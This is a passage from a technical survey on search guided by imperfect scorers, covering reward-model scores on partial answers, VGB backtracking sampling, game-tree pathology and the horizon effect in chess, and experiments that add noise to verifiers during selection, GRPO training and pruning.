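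A reward model's score for the first few dozen tokens of an answer can be fairly informative about its score for the whole answer. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) divided answers into blocks of 32 tokens and compared the score after each block with the same reward model's final score. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Assuming no ties, the scores after the first block put 71% of pairs of answers in the same order as the final scores did, and the scores after the third block put 92% in the same order.

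These measurements come from only 50 prompts, one base model and one reward model. Three blocks are also already three quarters of a 128-token answer. If the calculation pooled answers to different prompts, part of the correlation may reflect differences between prompts, which would not help a search choose among answers to the same prompt. The comparison also measures only truncation bias, because any misspecification affects the partial and final scores alike.

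Even rough early scores were useful in the main experiments, where the method, AdaSearch, picked the best of several candidates for each block. The researchers tried generating more candidates for early blocks (for example 64, 32, 16 and 8), the same number for every block (30 each), and more for late blocks. On average across eight models, GPT-4.1 judged the results less harmful than an unguided answer in 76.9% of comparisons when early blocks had more candidates, 75.4% when the split was even, and 72.5% when late blocks had more. Best-of-30, with the same number of generated tokens, reached 70.5%. Early choices could improve the answer more because the candidates' scores varied more, with the variance falling by almost half from the first block to the second.

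### Small errors that grow with length

A search that uses a partial score at every step also repeats its errors at every step. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analysed how these errors accumulate. Their aim is to sample good answers in the right proportions instead of finding the single highest-scoring one. If answers are either acceptable or not, each acceptable answer should appear as often as it does among the base model's acceptable answers. More generally, the target probability of an answer is proportional to

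base model's probability × weight

where the weight grows with the reward. The value of a fragment is the average weight of its continuations.

With exact values, *step-by-step sampling* reaches this target. It picks each next token with a probability proportional to the base model's probability for that token times the value of the fragment with that token added. Two examples show how it fails with inexact values.

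In the first, the base model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. A fragment without a c has a true value of (2/3)^(letters remaining), so a and b should be equally common. If the scorer overrates every fragment that ends in a by a small proportion ε, step-by-step sampling picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2.

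Over H letters, this adds about εH/4 extra a's. The number of a's in a correct sample has a standard deviation of √H/2, so the shift is about ε√H/2 standard deviations. With ε = 0.1:

| Length H | Correct average number of a's | Average with the biased scorer | Shift in standard deviations | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
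| 1,600 | 800 | 838 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 4.8 | 0.98 |

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. At 10,000 letters it is close to 1, its maximum, so the samples hardly overlap with samples from the correct distribution. Every string still satisfies the rule, so the bias doesn't matter to someone who needs only one acceptable string, but it makes the samples useless as a representative set.

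In the second example, answers consist of 0s and 1s, and each 1 multiplies an answer's probability in the target distribution by e. A correct sample therefore contains about 73% ones. The scorer lags by one step, so it gives each fragment the exact value of the fragment without its last digit. Both candidates for the next digit follow the same text, so they get the same score. Guidance has no effect, and half the digits are ones, as in the base model's answers. This happens even though every score is within a factor of two of the true value.

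A score that arrives one step late is still useful because it shows whether the previous digit was a good choice. The search must be able to backtrack to use this information.

### A random walk that can erase its last step

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, for value-guided sampling with backtracking. It generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. The algorithm starts with an empty answer and repeats these steps:

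1. Give each possible next token a weight equal to the base model's probability of that token times the score of the longer fragment.
2. Give the option of erasing the last token a weight equal to the score of the current fragment.
3. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise, pick one of the options with a probability proportional to its weight.

The algorithm cannot erase anything from an empty answer, and its only move from a finished answer is to erase the last token. After a fixed number of moves, it returns the current text if that is a finished answer and otherwise starts again.

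When the scores are exact, the weights of all the next tokens add up to the score of the current fragment, so adding and erasing are equally likely. If the scorer has overrated the current fragment, the weight for erasing is larger, so the walk is more likely to erase than to add.

Suppose openings A and B are equally likely and the base model finishes each correctly half the time. Both have a true value of 0.5, but the scorer gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. A final check gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. Step-by-step sampling returns the correct answer that begins with A 80% of the time, when it should return it 50% of the time. VGB also enters A four times as often as B from the start. But at A, the weights are 0.8 for erasing and 0.5 for finishing correctly, so 62% of its moves from A are erasures, compared with 29% from B.

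In the long run, these differences cancel exactly. Each text is linked to the text one token shorter, and the link's weight is the base model's probability of the longer text times its score. VGB follows links in proportion to these weights, so in the long run it visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer has only one link, whose weight depends on the final score and not on any partial score. In the example, this weight is 0.25 × 1 for both correct answers, so the walk visits them equally often. Errors in the partial scores change only how much time the walk spends on unfinished text.

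The final check must therefore be exact. The main theorem also requires every partial score to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The distribution of finished answers then comes as close to the target as desired, in a number of moves that grows roughly as

H² × (1 + ε)⁴

Here H is the number of steps in an answer. The factor H² arises because the walk moves back and forth instead of going straight to the end. A run may end at a finished answer only about one time in H, so the algorithm may need about H runs, which brings the total computation to order H³.

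For a 100-token answer, H³ is a million steps, while step-by-step sampling takes 100. Making the walk stay longer at finished answers would reduce the number of steps to order H². When good answers are rare, even order H³ is far fewer steps than drawing whole answers and discarding the bad ones would take. In the three-letter example, a random string of 100 letters has about a 2.5 in a billion billion chance of containing no c.

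### When a biased partial score is harmless

If a bias multiplies the scores of all fragments of the same length by the same number, it doesn't change their ranking or proportions, so beam search and step-by-step sampling make the same choices as they would without it.

A bias that differs between fragments can also be safe if the scorer is *consistent*, which Rohatgi and colleagues define as giving scores that are the exact value function for some other reward. Each fragment's score is then the average of the scores one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Step-by-step sampling with a consistent scorer draws from a slightly wrong distribution, but the error does not grow with length. The scorer in the three-letter example is not consistent, because it raises a fragment's score for ending in a and drops the bonus if the next letter is b. Ordinary regression training does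 not guarantee consistency.

When VGB is used with an exact final check, even large, inconsistent biases in the scores don't change the final distribution, as long as the relative error is bounded. Giving a score of zero to a fragment that could lead to a good answer breaks this condition, and the walk never enters that fragment. Beam search can lose good answers in a similar way after a much smaller error, as in the mathematics experiments.

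A scorer with a small absolute error can still fail to guide a search. Suppose only one string of 40 binary digits is correct. Given the first 20 correct digits, random guessing has about a one in a million chance of completing the string. A scorer that gives zero to every fragment of up to 20 digits is off by at most about one in a million on those fragments, but the search has to guess the first half of the string without help from the scorer.

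Low average error on the base model's own answers, which training on its completions usually provides, is also not enough. The base model may rarely write the openings that good answers need, so a scorer can be useless on those openings and still have low average error. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that low mean squared error is not enough for step-by-step generation, although it was enough for Huang and colleagues' guarantees about finished answers.

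A weaker guarantee holds when the relative error is small on average over the target's own answers, and it requires no exact final check. For most of those answers, VGB's probability is too low by at most a factor proportional to H, so a later best-of-N step can still find good ones. The bound on the number of moves rises to order H⁵.

Beam search can fail even when it scores each unfinished answer by its exact average reward. Suppose an answer has 20 random binary digits. If the first digit is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If the first digit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1/1,024. By the tenth digit, a beam search that keeps up to 512 paths has dropped every path that begins with 0, so it ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling answers in proportion to their rewards gives an average reward of at least 1/3. Beam search would succeed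 if it scored each unfinished answer by the reward of its best continuation instead of the average.

### Tests on brackets and code

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first finished answer to save time, which can bias the results. In the example with openings A and B, the first correct answer begins with A 68% of the time, which is closer to the correct 50% than the 80% from step-by-step sampling.

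One test used strings of 32 round and square brackets in which every bracket had to close in the right order. The researchers trained a small language model on strings with mostly square brackets, then had it complete a string whose first 16 brackets were all round. They trained a value function on 10,000 of these completions. They compared VGB with blockwise versions of best-of-N and rejection sampling, using various block lengths and up to 32 candidates per block, which allowed these methods as many calls to the base model as VGB. No setting beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct completions.

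The gains on code were smaller. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Both VGB and step-by-step sampling used an exact final check, so the comparison concerned how closely their valid test cases matched the target distribution:

| Measure | VGB | Step-by-step sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the distribution of lengths (lower is better) | 69.8 | 92.2 |
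| Share of distinct test cases | 37.4% | 37.0% |

The difference in lengths was a little over twice its standard error, and the difference in distinct test cases was negligible. Step-by-step sampling was slightly ahead on a third measure, the types of object in the test cases, but the difference was within the standard error.

VGB also helped in a test without a trained scorer. The same Qwen model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e", and the partial score checked only whether an "e" had already appeared. With this score, step-by-step sampling can produce openings that are hard to finish naturally. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent across a broad range of settings. In most of the experiments, the improvement required more computation.

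### Backtracking in image generation

Many image generators start with random noise and remove it in stages. The unfinished answer is then a noisy image, and adding some noise back corresponds to erasing a token. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) extended VGB to this setting.

The finished images provably follow the target distribution in the long run, however inaccurate the partial scores are, if the final reward is exact and the steps that add noise match those that remove it. Less accurate partial scores slow the process without changing the target, provided the scores stay above a minimum. A mismatch between adding and removing noise can leave a bias that more computation does not remove.

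Jeon and Tao checked this on points in a plane, where they knew the correct distribution, and deliberately distorted the partial scores. With strong distortion, the distance from the target fell from 2.78 after 512 finished samples per chain to 1.07 after 32,768. With exact partial scores, it was 1.00. Other guided methods remained off target, including one that also adds noise back. At each move, the algorithm compares a small set of candidates, and the candidates for going back must include the previous state. In a test with four candidates in each direction, leaving out the previous state increased the distance from 0.88 to 2.26.

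The experiments on large image models used a faster search that aims for high rewards and does not inherit the guarantee. They covered 100 prompts and used HPSv2, a learned model of human preferences, as the reward. At about 65,000 model evaluations per image, the new search scored 52.0, while a guided method that never backtracks had levelled off at 45.7. The new search also scored higher, 0.778 to 0.745, on a separate measure of how well the images matched the prompts, which it did not optimise.

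Continuing from an earlier image instead of restarting from fresh noise helped mainly when the search could also use the gradient of the score to steer each step. With gradients, it raised HPSv2 from 39.2 to 45.6 at about 4,100 evaluations. Without gradients, HPSv2 rose only from 32.2 to 32.7.

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the goal was to produce faces with ten chosen attributes. The new search using gradients scored 0.948 out of 1 after 515 evaluations, while the generator's usual gradient guidance scored 0.929 after 1,023.

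The method also planned paths for groups of robots, which had to reach their goals without colliding. At the largest budget, it solved 84.8% of the problems, compared with 71.2% for the next-best method. At small budgets, it did worse than two other methods that also revisit earlier noise levels, probably because the extra scoring used much of the computation.

A computer can check a robot plan for collisions, so the final reward for that task is close to what people want. HPSv2, however, is a proxy for what people want, and going back to correct partial scores does not fix a misspecified final score.

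## Looking further ahead in games

A chess program also has to score unfinished games, because it cannot follow every line of play to the end. It looks a fixed number of turns ahead and scores the positions there with an *evaluation function*, a quick estimate such as a count of each side's pieces. It then works backwards by *minimax*, assuming that it will choose the move with the highest score and its opponent will choose the move with the lowest. The evaluation function is a proxy for a position's true value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly.

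Programmers had long seen that deeper search made chess programs stronger, but the first attempts to explain this mathematically gave the opposite result. Beal's 1980 analysis suggested that searching deeper should make the scores less reliable, as he recalls in *The Nature of Minimax Search* (1999). Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that in infinitely many games, deeper search makes the choice of move increasingly random unless it reaches the end of the game. This effect became known as *game-tree pathology*.

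### How a small error grows

In one kind of game, the player to move always has two options, and every position is either a win or a loss for that player. A position is a win if at least one option leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if both leave the opponent in a won position. If positions at the same level are independent and a share w of them are wins, then a share w² of the positions one turn earlier are losses. The proportions stay the same from level to level if 1 − w = w², which gives w ≈ 0.618.

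Now suppose the evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, with the same small probability ε. The program looks one turn ahead and works out the value of the current position from the two scores:

| Current position | How often it occurs | What makes the program misjudge it | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss | 38.2% | A mistake about either option | 2ε |
| A win with one winning move | 47.2% | A mistake about the winning move | ε |
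| A win with two winning moves | 14.6% | Mistakes about both moves | ε², which is negligible |

The average error is 0.382 × 2ε + 0.472 × ε, or about 1.24ε. A direct evaluation of the current position would have had an error of only ε, so looking ahead has made the judgement worse. Each further turn multiplies the average error by 1.24 again. With an evaluation function that is wrong 1% of the time:

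| Turns searched | Error on lost positions | Error on won positions | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.9% |

More options make the error grow faster. With b options and a share k of lost positions, the error grows by a factor of bk/(1 − k) per turn. Beal gives this factor as 1.62 for five options, 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for forty.

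The errors here are pure noise, which at worst wasted part of the search in best-of-N. Minimax is more vulnerable because it does not average the scores, so one wrong score can decide the value of a position. A deeper search includes more scores that could be wrong.

Eventually the search loses all information about the position. In the two-option game, an evaluation function with a 1% error rate labels 38.4% of positions as losses, when the correct share is 38.2%. This difference grows by a factor of about 1.24 per turn, alternating between too many apparent losses and too many apparent wins. After 30 turns of backward reasoning, 99.8% of positions look lost, whatever their true value, and after 31 turns almost all look won. Every move then gets the same score, so the program picks one at random. Nau's proof uses the same mechanism and covers almost every evaluation function whose errors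 are independent and equally likely for wins and losses.

### Tests on games with known results

In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983), Nau tested this on a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each marked at random as a win for one of the two players. The players take turns cutting the board into equal strips and keeping one, until only one square remains. The player it is marked for wins. The evaluation function is the share of the remaining squares marked as wins for the player who has just moved.

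The values of squares in different parts of this board are unrelated. Nau therefore built a second version in which related positions have similar values. Each move adds or subtracts a point at random, and the final total determines the winner. Two positions that differ only in the last move share all their earlier points.

The table shows how often a program chose correctly between a winning and a losing move, seven turns before the end. Guessing would be right half the time. Each figure comes from 3,200 simulated games.

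| Turns searched | Unrelated positions, 2 options | Unrelated positions, 5 options | Related positions, 2 options | Related positions, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With five options per turn and unrelated positions, each extra turn of lookahead lowered accuracy until the search came within one move of the end, though even the worst result was slightly better than guessing. With two options, deeper search helped even when positions were unrelated. The evaluation function becomes more accurate as the board shrinks, and in such a short game this apparently outweighed the growth of errors. Improving accuracy does not always prevent pathology, since an earlier study by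 Nau found it in Pearl's game, where the evaluation function also became more accurate.

Pearl suggested replacing minimax with a rule that treats the scores as probabilities. Suppose that after move A, the opponent can choose between two positions, each of which the program has a 60% chance of winning. After move B, the chances are 50% and 90%. Minimax chooses A, because its worst case is 60% and B's is 50%. But a perfect opponent will find a winning reply if there is one, so the program wins only if both positions are wins for it. If the chances are independent, that probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% for A and 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% for B, so B is the better move.

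Nau found that a rule of this kind avoided pathology on the unrelated boards and chose the right move more often than minimax did. On the related boards, the two rules were almost equally accurate. In a tournament of 3,200 games, the new rule won only slightly more often than minimax.

### Why chess programs gain from depth

Most chess moves change only a small part of the board, so the positions they lead to usually have similar values. Beal added this similarity to his model in 1982. In a fraction f of cases, all the options from a position have the same value, and in the rest the values are random, as before. In the two-option game, the error stops growing when f is about 0.42. At f = 0.7, it shrinks by about a quarter per turn, so a 1% error falls to about 0.23% after five turns instead of rising to 2.9%.

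Beal then counted real positions from the chess endgame of king and pawn against king, where the result of every position is known. All the options had the same value in 77% of positions with the pawn on one of the central or bishop's files, and in 86% with the pawn at the edge of the board. A random arrangement would have given about 25%. These counts correspond to values of f between 0.7 and 0.8, which are high enough for deeper search to help at every number of options that Beal considered.

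Pearl doubted that similarity was strong enough in chess as a whole. *Search Versus Knowledge*, by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, reports his point that a player can deliberately ruin almost any good position with one move. He credited the success of minimax to traps, which end the game early. The result of a finished game is certain, and the positions just before the end are easier to judge. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* (1985) cites analyses in which pathology disappears once the chance that a position ends the game passes a threshold.

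The earlier calculation gives a rough threshold for early endings. Suppose a share t of positions at every level are finished games, with the usual mix of wins and losses, and the program scores them without error. The growth factor in the two-option game then falls to 1.24 × (1 − t), which is below 1 when t exceeds 19%. Without early endings, the evaluation function would have to make 19% fewer errors at each deeper level for searching further ahead not to reduce accuracy. Nau reports that Pearl's condition was a reduction of more than 50% per level. Beal's model requires that large a reduction only with about eleven or more options.

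Real evaluation functions also give finer scores than "win" or "loss". In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek (2008) replaced Beal's two values with real numbers and added normally distributed noise. The pathology vanished, even though neighbouring positions were no more alike than in Beal's model. Each move changes a position's value by a limited amount, so positions near an even start are close to even, while later ones can be clearly won or lost. Moderate noise rarely makes a clear win look like a loss, so Beal's assumption of a constant error rate at every depth is unrealistic.

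Luštrek also explains how minimax can reduce noise. If the program underrates its best move, another good move may score higher and partly make up for the error. Suppose two moves are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher score is too high by 0.56 on average because of the optimizer's curse, but its standard deviation is only 0.83. The overall (root-mean-square) error is still exactly 1. Minimax has turned some of the random error into a bias, which is harmless if it is the same for every move.

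Sadikov and colleagues observed this trade-off in the endgame of king and rook against king. They took a table with the exact number of moves to checkmate for all 28,056 distinct positions, added normally distributed noise, and searched up to 32 turns ahead. Searching deeper did not make the scores much more accurate, and with heavy noise it made them less accurate. Most of the error was bias, which arose at the deepest level of the search, where White picked the lowest of several noisy estimates. The error that remained after subtracting the bias fell sharply with depth.

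Deeper search also improved White's play when the noise was below 3 moves, bringing White closer to the fastest possible checkmate, up to a limit that depended on the noise. With noise of 5 moves or more, White could not force checkmate within the 50 moves allowed. The endgame contained similar neighbouring positions and many traps, but neither made the scores themselves accurate. A test of the scores' accuracy alone would not have shown the benefit of search.

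Search can help even when the evaluation function contains no knowledge. Beal mentions a 1994 study in which he and a colleague found that minimax could improve on random scores. The likely reason is that the highest of many random numbers tends to exceed the highest of a few, so the search favours positions that leave the program more options, which is often an advantage in chess.

### Pathology in real games

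The later studies largely agree on what makes pathology more likely. Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007) varied three properties of simulated games together. Pathology increased with more options per turn and decreased with finer scores and greater similarity between neighbouring positions. Luštrek explains that coarse scores are harmful because each round of minimax discards the most extreme values, so a scale with few values soon shrinks to two, as in the win/loss game. More options speed this up, because each choice keeps only one of the b scores.

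Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, confirmed these trends in real games. They tested two chess endgames, a modified version of kalah (a board game played with seeds and pits) and the 8-puzzle, in which one player slides numbered tiles into order. In all of them, looking further ahead led to worse decisions in some situations. Pathology is therefore more common than the success of chess programs suggests, but deeper search can still improve decisions overall in a game that has such situations.

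A single search depth for the whole game is therefore a poor choice. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every game has some pathological regions, and their program stops searching early when it detects one. In kalah, the program made better decisions than ordinary minimax.

Luštrek found mild pathology in a task with no opponent, finding routes on maps from commercial computer games. It came mainly from how the algorithm worked rather than from noise. The algorithm planned a new route only after moving as many steps as it had looked ahead, so a shallow search replanned more often. It also learned from experience, and learned best when it searched less deeply.

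### The horizon effect

The analyses above treat the evaluation function's mistakes mainly as noise. A fixed depth limit also causes truncation bias, because the program scores a position in the middle of an exchange as if the exchange were over. If a loss is coming, the program can choose moves that delay it just past the limit, so that the search no longer finds it. Chess programmers call this the *horizon effect*.

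Suppose a program looks three turns ahead and counts material in pawns. Its bishop, worth 3, is trapped, and the opponent can take it next turn. An ordinary move therefore scores −3. But the program can instead advance a pawn to attack the opponent's queen. The queen takes the pawn, the program makes another move, and the search stops with a score of −1. The program chooses the pawn advance, loses the pawn, and then loses the bishop anyway, for a total of −4.

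The program counts material correctly in every position it scores. The error comes from where the search stops, and minimax selects for it because any move that delays the loss past that point scores higher than accepting the loss. Searching two turns further would expose this delay, but another delaying move could hide the loss again.

A common remedy is to let the depth vary. In the *capture search* that Beal describes, the program continues past the limit as long as the player to move has captures to try. It uses the material count when no captures remain or none improves the player's position. In the example, the search now includes the capture of the bishop on the fourth turn, so the pawn advance scores −4 and the program keeps its pawn. The remedy is incomplete, because if the search had stopped at a point where the program was to move and had no captures, it would have used the material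 count at once and missed the threat to the bishop.

Beal treats capture search as a special case of *consistency search*, which stops only where a position's direct score matches the score from looking one turn ahead. As with verifiers for code, agreement between the scores is strong evidence that they are right only if their errors are independent. Beal concedes that the errors are not fully independent because the positions are so similar. The same similarity that protects minimax from noise therefore weakens this evidence.

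His alternative, *locked-value search*, stops only when no single wrong score could change the result. For example, the program might have two moves, each with two possible replies, and all four final positions might score 1. If one of those scores is wrong, the program still arrives at 1. Under this rule, the program spends little time on positions where one side is clearly ahead and searches further where the game is balanced. The rule protects against isolated errors, but a threat that lies beyond the search horizon on every line could distort all four scores.

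## Noise added on purpose and the point where guidance stops helping

The size of a scorer's error is usually unknown, but researchers can control it by adding errors to a good scorer on purpose. Their experiments show that how much error a system can tolerate depends on whether it uses the score to pick the final answer, train the model, prune unfinished answers or influence what the model writes.

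### Flipped verdicts in the final choice

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, started with an exact grader for GSM8K. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 problems. Hou graded all 16,384 answers, reversed each verdict with a fixed probability, and used the noisy verdicts for best-of-32 selection. Another verifier checked only the format of each answer.

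| How the system picks one of 32 answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact grader | 77.2% |
| Grader with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |
| Grader with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Format check only | 21.3% |
| Grader with 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| Random pick | 20.9% |

The exact grader's 77.2% is also the solve-at-least-once rate, so no selection method could do better on these answers.

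The formula for trusting a pass, from the section on computer code, predicts a smaller loss from 10% flips. With an average success rate of 0.209, the chance that a passing answer is correct is

0.209 × 0.9 / (0.209 × 0.9 + 0.791 × 0.1) = 0.70

The measured figure is only 53% because the problems differ in difficulty. For 23% of them, none of the 32 answers is right, so every answer that passes is wrong. If the other problems were all equally hard, the model would solve each one 27% of the time, and a passing answer would be correct 77% of the time. Over the whole set, that gives 59%.

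Differences in difficulty among the solvable problems further lower the share of passing answers that are correct. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, 79% of passing answers are correct. For two problems that it solves 5% and 55% of the time, the average share is 62%, because the share falls more on the harder problem than it rises on the easier one. At a 30% flip rate, applying the formula to the average success rate gives 38%, compared with a measured 29%.

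The scarcity of right answers explains the large loss better than similar scores do. Flipping 10% of the verdicts lets through about 8 wrong answers for every 19 right ones. Hou attributes the loss partly to the best candidates having very similar scores, but this doesn't apply to pass/fail verdicts, which have only two values.

The noisy grader beats a random pick at any flip rate below 50%, but it falls behind the majority vote somewhere between 10% and 30%. Linear interpolation between the measurements at those two rates puts the crossover near 16%. At a 30% flip rate, the grader still judges about 70% of individual answers correctly, but using it instead of the vote lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points.

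Asking this grader to judge an answer again would not help, because Hou's program decides whether to flip the verdict based on the answer's text, so the same answer always gets the same verdict. If three verdicts were independent, their majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time instead of 10%, and the formula's result would rise from 70% to 90%.

### The same flips during training

Hou also used the verdicts as rewards to train the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In this method, the model writes several answers to each problem, here eight. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards for their group more likely and the others less likely. After 80 training steps, Hou measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems with the exact grader:

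| Training reward | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.3% | – |
| Exact grader | 44.4% | – |
| Grader with 10% of verdicts flipped | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| Format check only | 26.0% | 22.5% |

At a 10% flip rate, best-of-32 lost 43% of its possible gain, but the flips had no measurable effect on training. An infrastructure failure prevented the same test at 30%, so Hou compared the 30% runs on 1,024 other problems after 60 steps. Those runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain from exact rewards, while best-of-32 kept 14% of its gain at the same flip rate.

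Training can average out the flipped verdicts because the flips are unrelated to an answer's content. Over 80 steps, the model receives about 20,000 verdicts, and the mistakes push it in different directions. Best-of-32 cannot average them out because it returns one answer based on one verdict. When the model is trained with the format check, the mistakes all push it in the same direction, so they do not cancel. By the end of that training, 97% of the answers had the right format, but few more were correct than at the start.

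Hou also gives a mathematical explanation. With a flip rate of ε, a right answer gets an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one gets ε, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε, or 0.8 at 10% flips. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Hou argues that this restores the gap exactly, which is too strong a claim.

But the flips also add variance. In a large group with 20% right answers, flipping 10% of the rewards raises the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.44, so the gap after dividing by the standard deviation is 73% of its original size. With 30% flips, it is 33%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes that flipped rewards weaken the training signal and lead to a worse final model. Hou's training software also rescales its steps when the signal weakens. This rescaling and averaging can together explain the small loss at 10% flips without exact cancellation.

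Flips also reinforce wrong answers. A group of eight wrong answers normally teaches the model nothing because all the rewards are equal. With 10% flips, at least one of the eight is marked correct in 57% of such groups, and training makes any answer marked correct more likely.

Only one training run used the exact reward, so the comparison is weak evidence for differences of a few points. The flips were also independent, whereas learned reward models often make the same mistake on many similar answers.

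### Noisy scores during pruning

Joo and Klabjan added normally distributed noise to PRM scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. They compared ordinary PRM beam search with maximin search, which favours a varied set of paths. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 lowered ordinary search's accuracy by a relative 12.7% and maximin's by 1.4%. At 3.0, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%.

With noise of only 0.1, ordinary search improved from 71% to 73%. This gain is doubtful because it represents only two more problems solved, and the paper elsewhere gives 76% as the noise-free accuracy of the same search. The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems only if ordinary search started at 71 correct answers and maximin at 74, not at the stated 76 and 79. If so, ordinary search fell to 62 and then 59, and maximin to 73 and then 70.

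In principle, a little noise can help by making the search less likely to pick the top-scoring answer. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale b, choosing the highest noisy score is equivalent to soft best-of-N, which picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(score/b). *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) shows that the expected quality of the chosen answer levels off as N grows. If true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and b is 0.5, the limit is two standard deviations above the mean. This limit helps when the highest scores are misleading, but when they are accurate, it makes the search pass over better answers.

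Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *SPECS*, tested noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their beam search writes several candidates for each step and continues from only one. The table shows its accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, without noise and then with it:

| Candidates per step | AMC23 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.2% → 43.3% | 69.3% → 76.7% | 39.3% → 30.7% |
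| 8 | 59.2% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 78.7% | 41.3% → 34.0% |
| 16 | 68.3% → 46.7% | 75.5% → 73.3% | 43.7% → 32.7% |

Noise lowered accuracy in seven of the nine settings. It also removed most of the benefit of a wider search. Going from 4 to 16 candidates raised average accuracy by 6.6 points without noise but by only 0.7 points with it. The individual figures are uncertain because AMC23 has only 40 problems and the other two tests used 100 each. In the other two settings, both on MATH-500, accuracy rose by 7.4 points with noise, which probably reflects variation between runs.

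SPECS speeds up beam search by letting a small model draft some of the steps. A comparison of Cemri and colleagues' two sets of results shows that SPECS lost 9.2 points to noise on average across the nine settings, while ordinary beam search with the large model lost 6.7. Its lead over that search shrank from 3.0 points to 0.5. These results are less favourable than their description of SPECS as remarkably robust to noise.

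Noise did less damage in a search for molecules. *MAST* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a molecule from simulated spectra, which record how it absorbs and scatters light. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a molecule in stages, proposes structures. A learned scorer compares them with the spectra, and Monte Carlo tree search decides which partly finished structures to develop. On 1,024 test cases, the search found the exact molecule 95.7% of the time with clean scores. Adding noise to the scores with a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 reduced this to 94.9%, 93.4% and 88.3%, respectively.

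Without tree search, the generator found the exact molecule in 79.1% of cases on the full test set. Even the noisiest search did about nine percentage points better, though the noise had removed almost half the benefit of searching. Tree search may tolerate noise well because it can return to a branch it scored badly at first. Best-of-N with clean scores and a similar number of generation steps reached 89.5%, but the same noise would lower that figure too.

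### Misleading hints to the generator

A system can also give guidance directly to the generator. MAST does this with a list of 103 molecular fragments and the estimated probability that each is present. Jia and colleagues corrupted this list in a separate test without tree search:

| List of fragments | Exact molecule found |
|---|---|
| Predicted from the spectra | 79.1% |
| Predicted, with 10% of entries flipped | 72.3% |
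| No list | 69.9% |
| Predicted, with 30% of entries flipped | 51.4% |
| Random | 29.5% |

With 10% flips, the list was still slightly better than none. With 30%, it was much worse, and a random list gave a result 40 percentage points lower than no list. A generator trained with accurate lists apparently relies on them too much to ignore a bad one.

Random hints also misled web-search agents in *PrimeSeeker* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). To collect good examples of web research for training a smaller model, the researchers had two strong models answer difficult questions by searching the web. Whenever a page contained evidence relevant to the known answer, a program copied the relevant sentences into a separate field, leaving out any that directly revealed the answer. In a control condition, the field held two to five words chosen at random from the page.

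The next table shows accuracy, with the average number of tool calls (searches and page visits) in brackets. The questions described each hidden intermediate clue with either two or three facts.

| Model and facts per clue | No highlights | Random highlights | Relevant highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, two | 52% (6) | 28% (71) | 54% (9) |
| Qwen3, three | 57% (7) | 34% (72) | 61% (10) |
| DeepSeek-V4, two | 51% (25) | 24% (50) | 56% (22) |
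| DeepSeek-V4, three | 59% (29) | 24% (57) | 66% (25) |

Random highlights lowered accuracy by 23 to 35 points, while relevant ones raised it by only 2 to 7. The random highlights also made searches longer, from about 7 tool calls to more than 70 with Qwen3. The models could still read the whole page, so the random highlights did harm by distracting them, not by hiding evidence.

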